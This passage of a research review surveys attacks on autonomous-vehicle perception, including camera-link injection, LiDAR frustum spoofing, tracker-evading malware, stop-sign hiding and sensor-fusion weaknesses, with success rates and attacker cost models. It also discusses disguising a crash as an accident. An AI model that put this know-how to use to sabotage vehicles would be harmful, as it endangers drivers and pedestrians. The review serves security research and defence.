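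Hallyburton and colleagues conclude that attacking only the camera has little effect on a car that also has LiDAR. In their test, large random errors in the camera's detections barely affected tracking, while errors of about half a metre in the LiDAR's detections made it much worse. But random errors are a poor guide to what an attacker could do by choosing the errors. The test also concerned where objects are, and LiDAR can't tell a red light from a green one, so the result is no reason to dismiss the attack by Peri and Wool.

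### A hidden pattern on the camera link

The experiments described so far used false scenes that a person would recognise as a sign or an obstacle. In *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) instead added a faint pattern to the real picture. They put a small computer between a USB camera and the machine running a YOLO detector. This computer read each frame, added the pattern, and appeared to the detector's machine as an ordinary camera.

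Wu and colleagues computed the pattern from the detector's gradient, so this was a white-box attack. The attacker needs access to the detection system to prepare the pattern, but not while the device is running. Wu and colleagues write that the attack does not rely on this access, which is true only of the running stage.

A universal pattern prepared on recordings from one simulated town made the detector report an average of 346 objects per frame in that town. On recordings from six other simulated towns, the average ranged from 25 to 100, whereas an older method produced about three at most. A pattern prepared in one place can thus flood the detector with false objects elsewhere, much as in the "overflow" experiment by Dede and colleagues. The tests used one type of detector and no vehicle, so they do not show whether the pattern would work on another model or affect driving.

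In *A practical man-in-the-middle attack on deep learning edge device*, Liu, He and colleagues (2023) came closer to a black-box attack on a data link by injecting thin strips of light into a camera's data lane. Wu and colleagues describe the method as a black-box local search and note that the hardware could add strips of only one colour. The attack targeted image classifiers, not detectors.

Researchers have also altered camera images without tampering with the data link. *CamPI* (2026) describes how to create stripes in a camera's images by injecting signals into its power supply. A camera that signed its images would probably sign the striped ones too, so the signature would not reveal the attack.

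### Malware that picks its moment

A hidden change has to get past the tracker, which smooths out brief errors. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) presents RoboTack, malware designed to exploit this smoothing. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where each object will be in the next frame and then corrects the prediction using the new detection. The filter is designed for random detection errors, which cancel out over time because some fall to the left and others to the right. RoboTack alters a few pixels in each frame so that an object's box keeps shifting slightly in the same direction. Each shift is no larger than an ordinary error, but the shifts add up. A car braking ahead can then appear to be leaving the lane.

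RoboTack also uses a small neural network to choose when to start the attack and how long to continue it, based on the distances, speeds and accelerations involved. The attack requires far more access than a black-box attacker would have, because the attacker needs the live camera feed to alter the images and the source code of the driving software to prepare the malware.

Jha and colleagues ran about 2,000 simulations with Apollo in five driving situations. RoboTack forced emergency braking in 75.2% of the relevant runs and caused accidents in 52.6%. Disturbing the apparent path of a randomly chosen road user, at a random time and for a random duration, forced emergency braking in 2.3% of runs and caused no accidents. The difference comes from choosing the target, timing and duration together, so it does not show the effect of timing alone.

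Pedestrians were easier targets than vehicles. RoboTack succeeded in 84.1% of runs involving pedestrians and 31.7% of runs involving vehicles. It needed to alter only 14 consecutive frames in the pedestrian runs, compared with 48 in the vehicle runs. The simulator stopped whenever the car came within four metres of an object, so the researchers set their safety limit at that distance. Some runs counted as accidents may therefore have ended before any contact.

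RoboTack altered only the camera images, while Apollo was also using other sensors. The results therefore count against the view that camera-only attacks are mostly harmless when a car has LiDAR. RoboTack's small errors, all in the same direction, did damage that large random errors did not do in tests by Hallyburton and colleagues, though the two groups used different software and measures.

Jha and colleagues cite a demonstration by Argus, a car security company, as evidence that an attacker could alter the camera feed. Argus hijacked an automotive-grade Ethernet camera that was not installed in a car and faked its video. The video was not encrypted or digitally signed, so the receiver could not detect the change. This demonstration used the hardware closest to production of any work described here, but it tested the camera link, not an AI component.

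### Steering and timing on small robot cars

Nguyen, Lee and Husain tested attacks on very small moving vehicles in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (March 2026). Their measurements come from a wheeled robot that follows a track at 1 to 2 metres per second, using one camera and a neural network that predicts the point to steer towards. They ran each attack ten times, with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack in each run.

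Researchers compared five classes of attack: the fast gradient sign method, its repeated version (PGD), man-in-the-middle attacks, delaying or dropping frames, and projecting false lane lines onto the track from outside the vehicle. They assumed an attacker who already controls the onboard software and knows the model fully, but only the first two classes use that knowledge of the model.

Steering deviation in the table is the difference from the average steering value in a run without an attack. The figure after ± is the standard deviation, which shows how much the result varied.

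| Attack | Steering deviation | Change in processing time | Change in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 ± 0.012 | – | – |
| Overwrite the model's output | 0.723 ± 0.708 | +2.1% | −0.3% |
| Replace frames with a synthetic road | 0.342 ± 0.072 | +9.0% | −0.8% |
| Add random noise to frames | 0.196 ± 0.048 | +8.4% | −1.2% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.272 ± 0.113 | +23.8% | −21.1% |
| PGD | 0.419 ± 0.163 | +3,360% | −68.5% |
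| Delay frames | 0.067 ± 0.029 | +1,317% | −75.4% |
| Drop frames | 0.083 ± 0.056 | +25.3% | −74.8% |
| Project false lane lines | 0.274 ± 0.125 | −6.5% | +4.0% |

Overwriting the model's output had the largest average effect on steering and almost no effect on timing. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, because the attack simply replaces its output. The steering effect varied widely, with a standard deviation almost as large as the average, although Nguyen and colleagues describe it as high and steady. Overwriting is also the only attack in the table whose steering effect they do not mark as statistically significant. The result supports the claim that overwriting can change the steering, but it is not enough to rank the attacks by strength.

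The synthetic road is more informative because it moved the steering about as much as the two gradient attacks did, varied less between runs and hardly slowed the robot, again without any knowledge of the model. PGD needed so much computing power that each frame took about 35 times as long as usual to process, so an attacker who computed such changes on the victim's own computer would be easy to notice. Preparing a universal pattern in advance, as Wu and colleagues did, avoids most of that computation.

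However, the experiment may not have tested the gradient attacks fairly. The fast gradient sign method changed each pixel by more than a fifth of its full range, which is easy to see. PGD, with the settings reported, started from random noise and then moved each pixel by at most a tenth of the largest change allowed, so most of what it added was noise. A better-tuned version might steer the robot further with a smaller change.

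Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how far the robots strayed from their path, so a large steering deviation does not necessarily mean that a robot left the track. The robots also moved at only 1 to 2 metres per second, so a delayed frame mattered much less than it would at road speeds. In a tenth of a second, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 20 centimetres, while a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. Delayed and dropped frames changed the robots' steering only slightly, but the effect may be larger at normal driving speeds.

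### False scenes and hidden changes

The table groups the experiments by what the attacker had to know about the model.

| Experiment | What the attacker altered | Knowledge of the model | What reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peri and Wool | Camera frames: inserted a sign or light | None | An off-the-shelf detector |
| Hallyburton and colleagues | LiDAR distances: invented, moved or replayed objects | None | Apollo in a simulator; other software on recordings |
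| Nguyen and colleagues, replacement and overwriting | Camera frames or the model's output | None | A small robot car |
| Liu and colleagues | Camera data: added strips of light | Found by search | Image classifiers |
| Jha and colleagues | Camera frames: shifted detections slightly | Source code | Apollo in a simulator |
| Wu and colleagues | Camera frames: added a faint pattern | Full | A detector on recordings |
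| Nguyen and colleagues, gradient attacks | Camera frames: added computed changes | Full | A small robot car |

An attacker who replaces data with a plausible false scene needs no knowledge of the model, because the attack relies on the model working correctly. Any detector built for driving should recognise a clear picture of a stop sign, whatever its architecture or training data. A minimal, hidden change to the data exploits a weakness that may exist in only one model, so an attacker without that model's parameters has to query it or use a surrogate model to find the weakness.

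An attacker who replaces the scene needs to know the data format and the timing, which they can study on another car of the same type. For some goals, they also need to know what is around the car. An invented obstacle can cause braking on almost any road, but to hide a particular pedestrian, the attacker has to find that pedestrian first. Finding a target may not be very hard. In the LiDAR experiments, the attacker's lightweight detector had a true positive rate of only 57%, but by following objects over several frames, it picked a real target 90% to 95% of the time.

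A false scene is also easier to contradict, because the driver can see that there is no stop sign and another sensor may show that the road is clear. A faint pattern leaves the picture looking normal and might pass plausibility checks more easily. But the pasted stop sign passed two such checks on public driving videos, so an attacker may have little reason to do the extra work of making a faint pattern unless the vehicle has better checks. None of these experiments tested both kinds of attack against the same checks, so they do not show how much harder the faint pattern would be to detect.

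## Do wrong AI outputs change how the vehicle drives?

A wrong AI output affects driving only if it gets past the downstream software. Trackers filter out brief errors, sensor fusion compares sources, some cars store signs they have already detected, and planners and controllers limit sudden changes. These safeguards stop many attacks that look strong when researchers test a detector alone. They are less effective against persistent errors, and an intruder on a data link can repeat an error in every frame.

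### Five missed frames in a row

A tracker typically uses two thresholds. It starts to follow an object only after the detector has reported it in H frames in a row, which filters out brief false detections. It drops the object only after R frames in a row without a matching detection, so it keeps following the object through short gaps. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites recommended values of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. Some driving software waits for fewer frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists thresholds of 3 and 5 frames for the open-source system Autoware, and 4 and 6 for Apollo.

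Suppose a tracker drops an object after five missed frames in a row, and an attack makes the detector miss each frame independently with probability 0.7. The probability that it misses five given frames is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

But the attack gets more than one chance, and over 20 frames the probability of at least one run of five misses is about 0.73. If the tracker waits for 60 missed frames, the same attack almost never succeeds. Even an attack that works on 98% of frames has only a 30% chance of hiding the object in all 60 given frames.

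Once the tracker has dropped the object, the threshold for picking it up again helps the attacker. If the tracker needs three detections in a row, and the detector still finds the object in 30% of frames, the probability that it finds the object in all three given frames is only 0.3³ ≈ 0.03.

These calculations assume that each frame is independent, which is rarely true. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the next. Suppose the detector still misses the object in 70% of frames overall, but 95% of misses are followed by another miss. The probability of missing it in five frames in a row is then 0.7 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.57, more than three times the estimate for independent frames. Conversely, an attack that hides the object in exactly four of every five frames succeeds 80% of the time, but the tracker never drops the object. The average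 success rate per frame is therefore not enough to predict what the tracker will do.

An attacker can also mislead the tracker without hiding the object for long. Jia and colleagues usually had to alter only two or three frames to send an object's track in the wrong direction. The RoboTack malware uses a related approach based on gradual shifts.

Waiting for more evidence before confirming a detection can be less safe. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) simulated jamming against a car approaching a pedestrian at 25 km/h. Confirming the pedestrian after two detections in two attempts was safer than confirming after nine in twelve. A longer window filters out more false detections but delays the response to a real pedestrian.

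### Hiding a stop sign until it is too late to brake

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop-sign detectors would make a car run the sign. They filmed printed, altered signs from 45 down to 4 metres away and measured how often each of four detectors missed them at each distance. They then ran a simulated car with a tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard controllers, randomly removing stop-sign detections at those rates.

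None of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car cross the stop line. The researchers tested speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), with ten runs at each speed. The strongest attack had an average success rate of 71.2% against the YOLOv2 detector.

That average makes the attack look stronger than it was. It gives equal weight to nine distance ranges. In the five ranges beyond 20 metres, the attack scored almost 100% because YOLOv2 did not detect even an unaltered sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

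The distance at which the detector misses the sign also matters. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, so the attacker has to keep the sign out of the tracker until the car is that close. One attack on YOLOv3 only lowered the detection rate at 15 to 20 metres from 100% to 90.4%, which left the tracker plenty of detections.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then adapted the attacks to the whole driving system, calling the result SysAdv. They concentrated on the distances that matter, from the farthest point at which the detector can see the sign down to the braking distance. They also changed how often the attack practised on each apparent size of sign. A sign of width L at distance D appears

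s = f · L / D

pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the car drives at a constant speed, the number of frames showing the sign at about size s is proportional to 1/s². A driving car therefore sees a small, distant sign in far more frames than a large one, but earlier attacks had practised on all sizes equally.

With both changes, the car ran the sign in about 70% of runs on average, compared with less than 30% with either change alone. The rate with both changes ranged from 10% to 100% across six combinations of attack and speed, and the 10% case needed a further adjustment. The adapted attack on YOLOv3 succeeded in 70.4% of frames on average, almost the same as the original attack on YOLOv2. Yet the adapted attack made the car run the sign in 40% of runs at 25 mph and in every run at 30 mph.

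The original attacks also succeeded in some tests. In one test at 35 mph, an original attack made the car run the stop sign in half of the trials with Autoware's tracker thresholds and gentle braking, but in none with harder braking. An existing attack that hides a pedestrian with a printed T-shirt caused collisions in about 47% of trials, and the adapted version caused them in 82%.

All these attacks were white-box, and the driving was only simulated. The simulator also removed detections independently within each distance range, so it may underestimate the effect of attacks that cause long runs of missed detections.

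### Cars that remember a sign

Some commercial cars keep a sign in memory for much longer than an ordinary tracker does. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, after testing four popular US car models from 2023 and 2024. They prepared three published sign-hiding attacks on two surrogate models, then tried them on the cars' recognition of stop and speed-limit signs.

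Of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car, 28 had no effect in any of three attempts. The other two, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs, worked every time. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers.

To test how long the cars keep a sign in memory, the researchers displayed one in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds and cleared it only after passing the sign's position. By comparison, trackers usually drop an object within three seconds.

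This memory makes hiding a sign harder and inventing one easier. Divide the approach to the sign into m periods, each just long enough for the car to memorise it, and let x be the attack's success rate in each period. To hide a sign, the attack must succeed in every period. To create a false sign, it needs to succeed only once:

hidden sign: xᵐ

false sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and creates a false one 97% of the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation, in which the success rate varies with distance, to measurements of existing white-box attacks. The success rate of one hiding attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and that of another from 87.1% to 45.1%. A false-sign attack from the same paper as the second hiding attack reached 87.6%.

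The formula treats the periods as independent. An intruder who alters every frame in the same way may succeed on all of them or on none, in which case the chance of hiding the sign is closer to x than to xᵐ.

The cars' memory also explains less of the low success rate than it first seems to. The one car without it resisted all six attacks, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Wang, Xie and colleagues describe memory as only one potential major factor.

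They also drove at just 5 mph, which gave the cars an unusually long time to see each sign. If a sign is visible from 30 metres and takes one second to memorise, the approach lasts about 13 such periods at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. With x = 0.9, the chance of hiding the sign would be about 24% at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. The researchers also judged success by the dashboard display, so the results do not show whether any car would have braked or changed speed.

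### Sensors that check each other

A car that combines camera and LiDAR data can reject an object that only one of the sensors detects. The review *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested with sensor fusion.

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the attacker shines a laser at the LiDAR from outside the car to create false distance readings. The attacker knows nothing about the perception model and does not see its outputs. When the researchers simulated a false car without considering the camera image, the attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of four fusion algorithms. It succeeded more often against the fourth, but nearly 40% of that algorithm's detections were false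 even without an attack.

They then designed the frustum attack, which makes false LiDAR data agree with the camera. Like moving objects along the line of sight, described in the previous section, it works because cameras measure distance poorly. The attacker places false LiDAR points in front of or behind a real car, inside the pyramid that widens from the camera through the car's detection box. The fusion software can then match these points to the camera's genuine detection. In one example, 20 false points scattered randomly about 7 metres behind a car shifted its apparent position, although the LiDAR had 238 genuine points on the car.

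All seven algorithms in the main test were vulnerable, including the four that use fusion. For nearly every target car 15 to 40 metres away, some combination of point count and distance created a false object. At 35 metres, the attack could make about half of the cars disappear, except with one algorithm. These are best-case figures for the attacker, because a car counted as vulnerable if any of many combinations worked. An attacker on the road would not know in advance which combination would work.

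The attack could also corrupt a tracker's output. In one case study, the researchers inserted ten false clusters over two seconds, and the tracker accepted eight as a car about to hit the victim. In another, five false positions in one second made a car ahead appear to accelerate away. Adaptive cruise control that relied on this track might speed up, but the researchers did not test this.

In one test, Apollo braked hard and stopped in its lane in response to a false object in front of a real car. The researchers altered recorded sensor data, ran Apollo on the recording, and replayed its commands in a simulator. The test shows that the attack can change a driving decision, but it covers only one scene, and the vehicle's movements did not affect later sensor readings.

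An intruder on the LiDAR link would not have to aim a laser at a moving car, but the comparison of 3D positions described earlier would probably still expose most of the false data.

An attacker who controls both the camera and the LiDAR can make their false data agree. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked both sensors at once and caused a collision in every simulated run with an industry-grade driving system. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) coordinates false camera and LiDAR data to create a false object that both sensors appear to detect. Its experiments feed the false boxes and points directly into the software instead of producing them with physical equipment, much as an intruder with access to both data streams could.

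### Why false stops are easier than missed obstacles

Missing a pedestrian is usually worse than braking for nothing, so a designer may choose a "safety first" rule under which the vehicle brakes if any sensor reports an obstacle. An attacker then needs to fool only one sensor to cause a false stop, but all of them to hide an obstacle.

Suppose a car has two sensors, and an attacker can fool each one independently with probability 0.3. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, the chance of a false stop is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 and the chance of hiding a real obstacle is 0.3² = 0.09. If the car brakes only when both sensors report one, these probabilities swap, so false stops become less likely but obstacles become easier to hide.

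An intruder who controls only the camera link can insert a false obstacle but can't remove a real one from the LiDAR data. Peri and Wool relied on the vehicle's precautionary behaviour when they argued that a stop sign inserted into the camera stream could stop a car.

Tracker thresholds also often make it easier to cause a false stop than to hide a real object. With the values that Jia and colleagues cite, the tracker accepts a false object after 0.2 seconds but drops a real one only after it has been missing for 2 seconds. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) used repeating patterns to make a stereo camera misjudge distance. In a real-world driving setting, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular driving framework. A complete stop may require a longer attack, and the effect also depends on how close the false object appears.

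### Two driving models under attack

Planners and controllers can also limit the effect of an error. Suppose a controller allows the steering wheel to turn by at most 100 degrees a second. At 20 commands a second, one false command can turn it by only 5 degrees before the next correct command arrives. If false commands continue for a full second, the wheel can turn by up to 100 degrees.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two end-to-end driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the Carla simulator. The tests were closed-loop, so each action changed what the car saw next. The attackers altered only the camera images and could neither query the models nor see their parameters. The first attack blurred the images, as sound waves can by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. The second added patterns designed to produce ghost objects, and the third added coloured strips like those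 caused by electromagnetic interference.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. For example, a collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light by 0.7. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.2. The table gives the scores under attack, with Transfuser first. The ghost-object results use the smaller of two limits on pixel changes, and the coloured-strip results use the most severe strips.

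| Attack | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 / 1.5 | 18 / 26.1 | 36 / 70 |
| Ghost objects | 23.4 / 70 | 1.1 / 70 | 60 / 42 |
| Coloured strips | 0.3 / 60 | 100 / 12.6 | 21.6 / 100 |

Continuous blur ruined the driving of both models, even though their other sensors still worked. Transfuser also collided when the blur affected only every eleventh frame, about twice a second. Brief errors can therefore affect how an end-to-end model drives, since it may not have a separate tracker to filter them out.

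The other results are too irregular to rank the attacks. Altering fewer frames sometimes did more damage, and Interfuser scored 100 under some attacks, higher than it scored with no attack. Sahu and colleagues used a single 1,130-metre route, and the scores look like they come from single runs. Scores of 60, 36 and 21.6, for instance, match one, two and three collisions with other vehicles on a completed route, so one chance collision can change the score greatly.

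Interfuser generally lost less of its score, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to a safety controller that restricts its actions. The same restrictions made it stop unnecessarily even without an attack, and it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector for these attacks, AD². It compares overlapping views from three cameras and checks whether consecutive images fit together. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as clean or as one of the three attacks, taking 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics processor. However, it had been trained on examples of the same three attacks. When the researchers tried a separate method that looks for unusual images without training on attacks, only the blur stood out clearly. They did not test AD² against an attacker who knew about it, or connect it to a controller that could bring the car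 to a safe stop.

### Which measurements are evidence of harm?

In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor, Garimella and colleagues argued that prediction errors alone do not show physical harm. They painted black lines on simulated roads and judged the attacks by whether the car left its lane or crashed. Right turns were the easiest to disrupt, and driving straight was harder, so a result from one manoeuvre may not apply to another.

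| Measurement | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Error per frame | The model gave a wrong output; the vehicle may not react |
| Wrong sign on the dashboard | The driver received false information; the car's motion may not change |
| Change in steering command | The software requested a different movement; the car may still stay in its lane |
| Unneeded braking | The attack changed the car's motion; the danger depends on how hard it brakes and who is behind |
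| Lane departure or collision | The attack caused unsafe driving |
| Driving score | Overall performance fell; the cause may be violations, an incomplete route or both |

Transfuser received almost the same driving score in two tests, although the car was far more dangerous in the second. The score should therefore appear alongside route completion and violation penalties. With severe coloured strips in every frame, the car had no recorded violations but scored 0.3 because it completed only about 3 metres of the route. With continuous blur, it completed 65% of the route but scored 0.1 because of penalties equivalent to about twelve collisions with other vehicles.

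## Why attack the AI instead of sending commands to the brakes or steering?

Someone who has broken into a car's onboard system may be able to command the brakes directly. Misleading a model is more work and can fail in more ways, because a wrong detection has to pass through trackers, sensor fusion and controllers before it affects the brakes. An intruder who can do either will therefore usually do better with direct commands. Attacking the AI makes most sense for an intruder who can reach the camera's network but not the brakes, or for a saboteur who needs a crash to look like an accident.

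### Attackers choose the cheaper method

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue against expecting sophisticated attacks on AI, because attackers weigh costs against benefits and simple tricks are usually enough. A model is also only one component of a larger system, so an attacker can often reach the same goal through another component.

Part of their evidence comes from phishing, in which criminals imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, a security company's image-based detector marked 9,174 web pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through about half of them and picked out 100 that might be adversarial examples. The most common tricks were restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20), none of which requires a gradient. The researchers concede that they cannot prove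 how an attacker made a given page. Their sample may also contain too many clumsy attacks, because the detector would not have marked a page as uncertain if the page had fooled it completely.

The number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning pair used only 320 queries but finished on the last of the 42 days. The third-placed entrant, working alone, used 608 queries but finished on day 12. For a car, query counts leave out the work of learning the camera's data format and getting a bench unit to run, which may well take more effort than the queries.

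Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) point out in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that the break-in needed to attack a model often makes attacking it unnecessary. For example, someone who could secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record. Similarly, an intruder in a car's computer system who can forge a braking request has little reason to alter camera images to produce one.

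Raff and colleagues rate black-box evasion attacks as realistic, but they have in mind an attacker who queries a model through an online service without breaking in. In a car, the attacker has to break into the onboard system first and may still know nothing about the model.

Work on other kinds of AI reaches similar conclusions. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) recommends that testers prioritise simple techniques, because real adversaries are more likely to try them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. Both papers draw on Apruzzese and colleagues, so their support is not fully independent.

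These arguments apply mainly to attacks that rely on gradients, queries or surrogate models, and much less to attacks that show the AI a false scene. Pasting a stop sign into a camera stream, for example, requires no gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves cite a study in which real cars stopped for a projected "phantom" figure, an attack that succeeds even though the system responds as its developers intended.

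### No confirmed case from inside a vehicle

There is no confirmed public case of an attacker misleading a vehicle's AI from inside its onboard network. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and got two results for the keyword "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reported in a conference presentation of the work that they had found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

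Two searches of recent news also found no such case. One was for hacked or remotely controlled robotaxis, and the other was for car hacking, ransomware and fleets. They did not cover incident databases or the car industry's own reports, so they could have missed a case that never reached the news.

The searches found attacks that did not involve a vehicle's AI. *A BYD Shark 6 Hack Shows the Risks of Connected Cars* (Paganini, 2026) describes a remote hack that gave control of the vehicle's lights, audio and cabin surveillance. In 2025, a far more damaging attack used ransomware against the operations of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (The Star, 2026) reports that this attack dented the UK economy.

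### Are the brakes harder to reach than the camera?

Peri and Wool have their thief target the camera's data partly because filtering gateways protect the CAN bus in modern cars. They cite earlier research for this and did not test a gateway themselves. Their test car provides little evidence either way, because its sensors were connected through an Ethernet switch to a PC running experimental software. The camera's data may be harder for an intruder to reach in a production car.

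The best-known remote break-ins suggest that the brakes and steering are not always harder to reach than the AI's camera images. In the Jeep and the Nissan Leaf, researchers got from the head unit to the steering. If a camera had its own cable to the driving computer, they would have had no direct path to its images.

An intruder who controls the driving computer has even less reason to mislead the AI. The gateway must let that computer's braking and steering requests through, so the intruder can simply send forged ones from it. Network separation therefore makes attacking the AI the better option only for an intruder who has reached the camera's network but not the driving computer or the CAN bus.

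Better protection for commands could make this situation more common. Peri and Wool mention Secure Onboard Communication, part of an industry standard that adds authentication to internal messages. A brake ECU that checks authentication should reject a command forged by an outsider, but it would accept a genuine command from a driving computer misled by a fake image. Raff and colleagues predict more generally that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option.

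### Letting the car do the braking

A fake stop sign leaves the difficult job of stopping safely in traffic to the ADAS.

But an attacker can use the car's driving skill without fooling a model. If the attacker inserts a false object into the detector's results, or fakes a request from the planner for a gentle stop, software further down the chain still works out the details. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, changed their robot car's steering by overwriting the model's output. Altering images is worthwhile mainly when the attacker cannot reach any of these later points.

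Some cars would not respond to a fake stop sign, because their driver assistance displays signs but does not stop for them. In cars that do stop, a driver who sees no sign can press the accelerator. A passenger in Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi launched in Austin in September 2026, cannot do this because the car has no pedals or steering wheel, as 林 (2026) reports in *無人計程車最大風險是駭客 專家：仍比人類開車安全*.

The car's driving skill is also more useful to some attackers than others. Its software tries to avoid collisions, which helps an attacker who wants a smooth stop but hinders one who wants a crash.

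### Would it pass for an ordinary mistake?

Driving systems sometimes brake for no reason or miss an obstacle even when nobody is attacking them, so a crash caused by false data might look like an ordinary perception error. Apruzzese and colleagues had a similar problem with phishing pages, where they found it extremely difficult to tell a true adversarial example from educated guessing. They wrote that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. Because investigators might not recognise an attack on a vehicle's AI, the lack of confirmed cases is limited evidence that none have happened.

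Whether they would recognise it depends on what the car records:

| What the car stores | Pasted stop sign | Faint pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Object lists and commands only | Looks like a false detection | Looks like a false or missed detection |
| Images as the detector received them | Shows a sign that was not on the road | Looks normal, but close analysis might reveal the pattern |
| A separate copy of the images, saved inside the camera | Differs from the received image | Differs from the received image |

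A forged braking command could leave a clearer trace than an attack on the AI. If the car logs both braking requests and braking, the record would show that the brakes acted without a request from the driving computer. An intruder could avoid this mismatch by forging the request inside that computer.

The break-in may also leave traces, whether the attacker targets the AI or sends direct commands. An attacker with a remote maintenance account might be able to delete them, which would help hide direct commands too. One unexplained stop looks like an error, but an attack is easier to notice when fifty cars of the same model stop at the same moment. None of the experiments described so far included a crash investigation, so it is unclear how well real vehicle records would expose altered data.

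Making an attack look like an accident is different from hiding who carried it out, which attackers can do without involving AI. A loose group of cybercriminals first claimed the Jaguar Land Rover attack, but The Star reports that investigators now see Russian involvement.

### One attack for a whole fleet

Cars of the same type often run the same software, so an attacker could study one car and prepare an attack for many. If the versions match, the attack does not have to transfer to a different AI model, but it still has to work in different scenes. For example, the pattern Wu and colleagues prepared in one simulated town produced far fewer false objects in other towns.

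Software updates are another obstacle for attackers. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. They suggest that retraining a model every few months could make prepared attacks stop working. Cars that miss an update would remain vulnerable to the old attack.

Attacks that make a vehicle stop when it shouldn't seem easier to reuse than other attacks. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested attacks on three driving systems, NEAT, TCP and Rails. The stopping attacks often worked across systems, while attacks with other goals had to be adapted more to each one.

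However, an attacker can also reuse direct commands across a fleet. Let F be the cost of developing an attack, v the cost of breaking into each car, n the number of cars and p the chance of success in each. The average cost per success is then

(F/n + v) / p.

As an invented example, suppose each break-in costs 1 unit. An attack on the AI costs 100 units to develop and works in half of the cars, while direct commands cost 50 units to develop and work in 80%. For one car, the cost per success is 202 units for the AI attack and about 64 for direct commands. For 1,000 cars, it falls to 2.2 and 1.3, so a larger fleet can narrow the gap without making the AI attack cheaper. If a gateway cuts the success rate of direct commands to 10%, their cost per success for 1,000 cars rises to 10.5, and the AI attack becomes the cheaper option.

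An attacker also needs a way into all those cars, and some ways in make attacking the AI unnecessary. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* describes flaws, since fixed, that exposed every connected car from two manufacturers. A thief could have used the flaws without knowing anything about the cars' AI.

### A thief, an extortionist and a saboteur

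Smooth driving, disguise and fleet scale matter to different attackers in different ways.

| Attacker | Smooth driving | Looking like an accident | Reaching many vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo thief | Essential, to avoid damaging the cargo | Helpful until the thief has left | Rarely needed |
| Extortionist | Not needed to halt a fleet | Unhelpful, because the victim must know about the attack | Valuable |
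| Saboteur | Unhelpful if the aim is a crash | Valuable if the saboteur needs deniability | Depends on the target |

For the **cargo thief**, attacking the AI makes sense if the camera's network is within reach, the brakes are not, and the truck will stop for a false sign without the driver overriding it. Even then, the thief may have simpler options, such as holding up a real stop sign or pulling in front of the truck and braking. Peri and Wool regard attacks from outside the vehicle as less practical because they require equipment at planned places along the route, but the thief has to be where the truck stops anyway to take the cargo. Someone who wants the vehicle itself could wait until it is parked.

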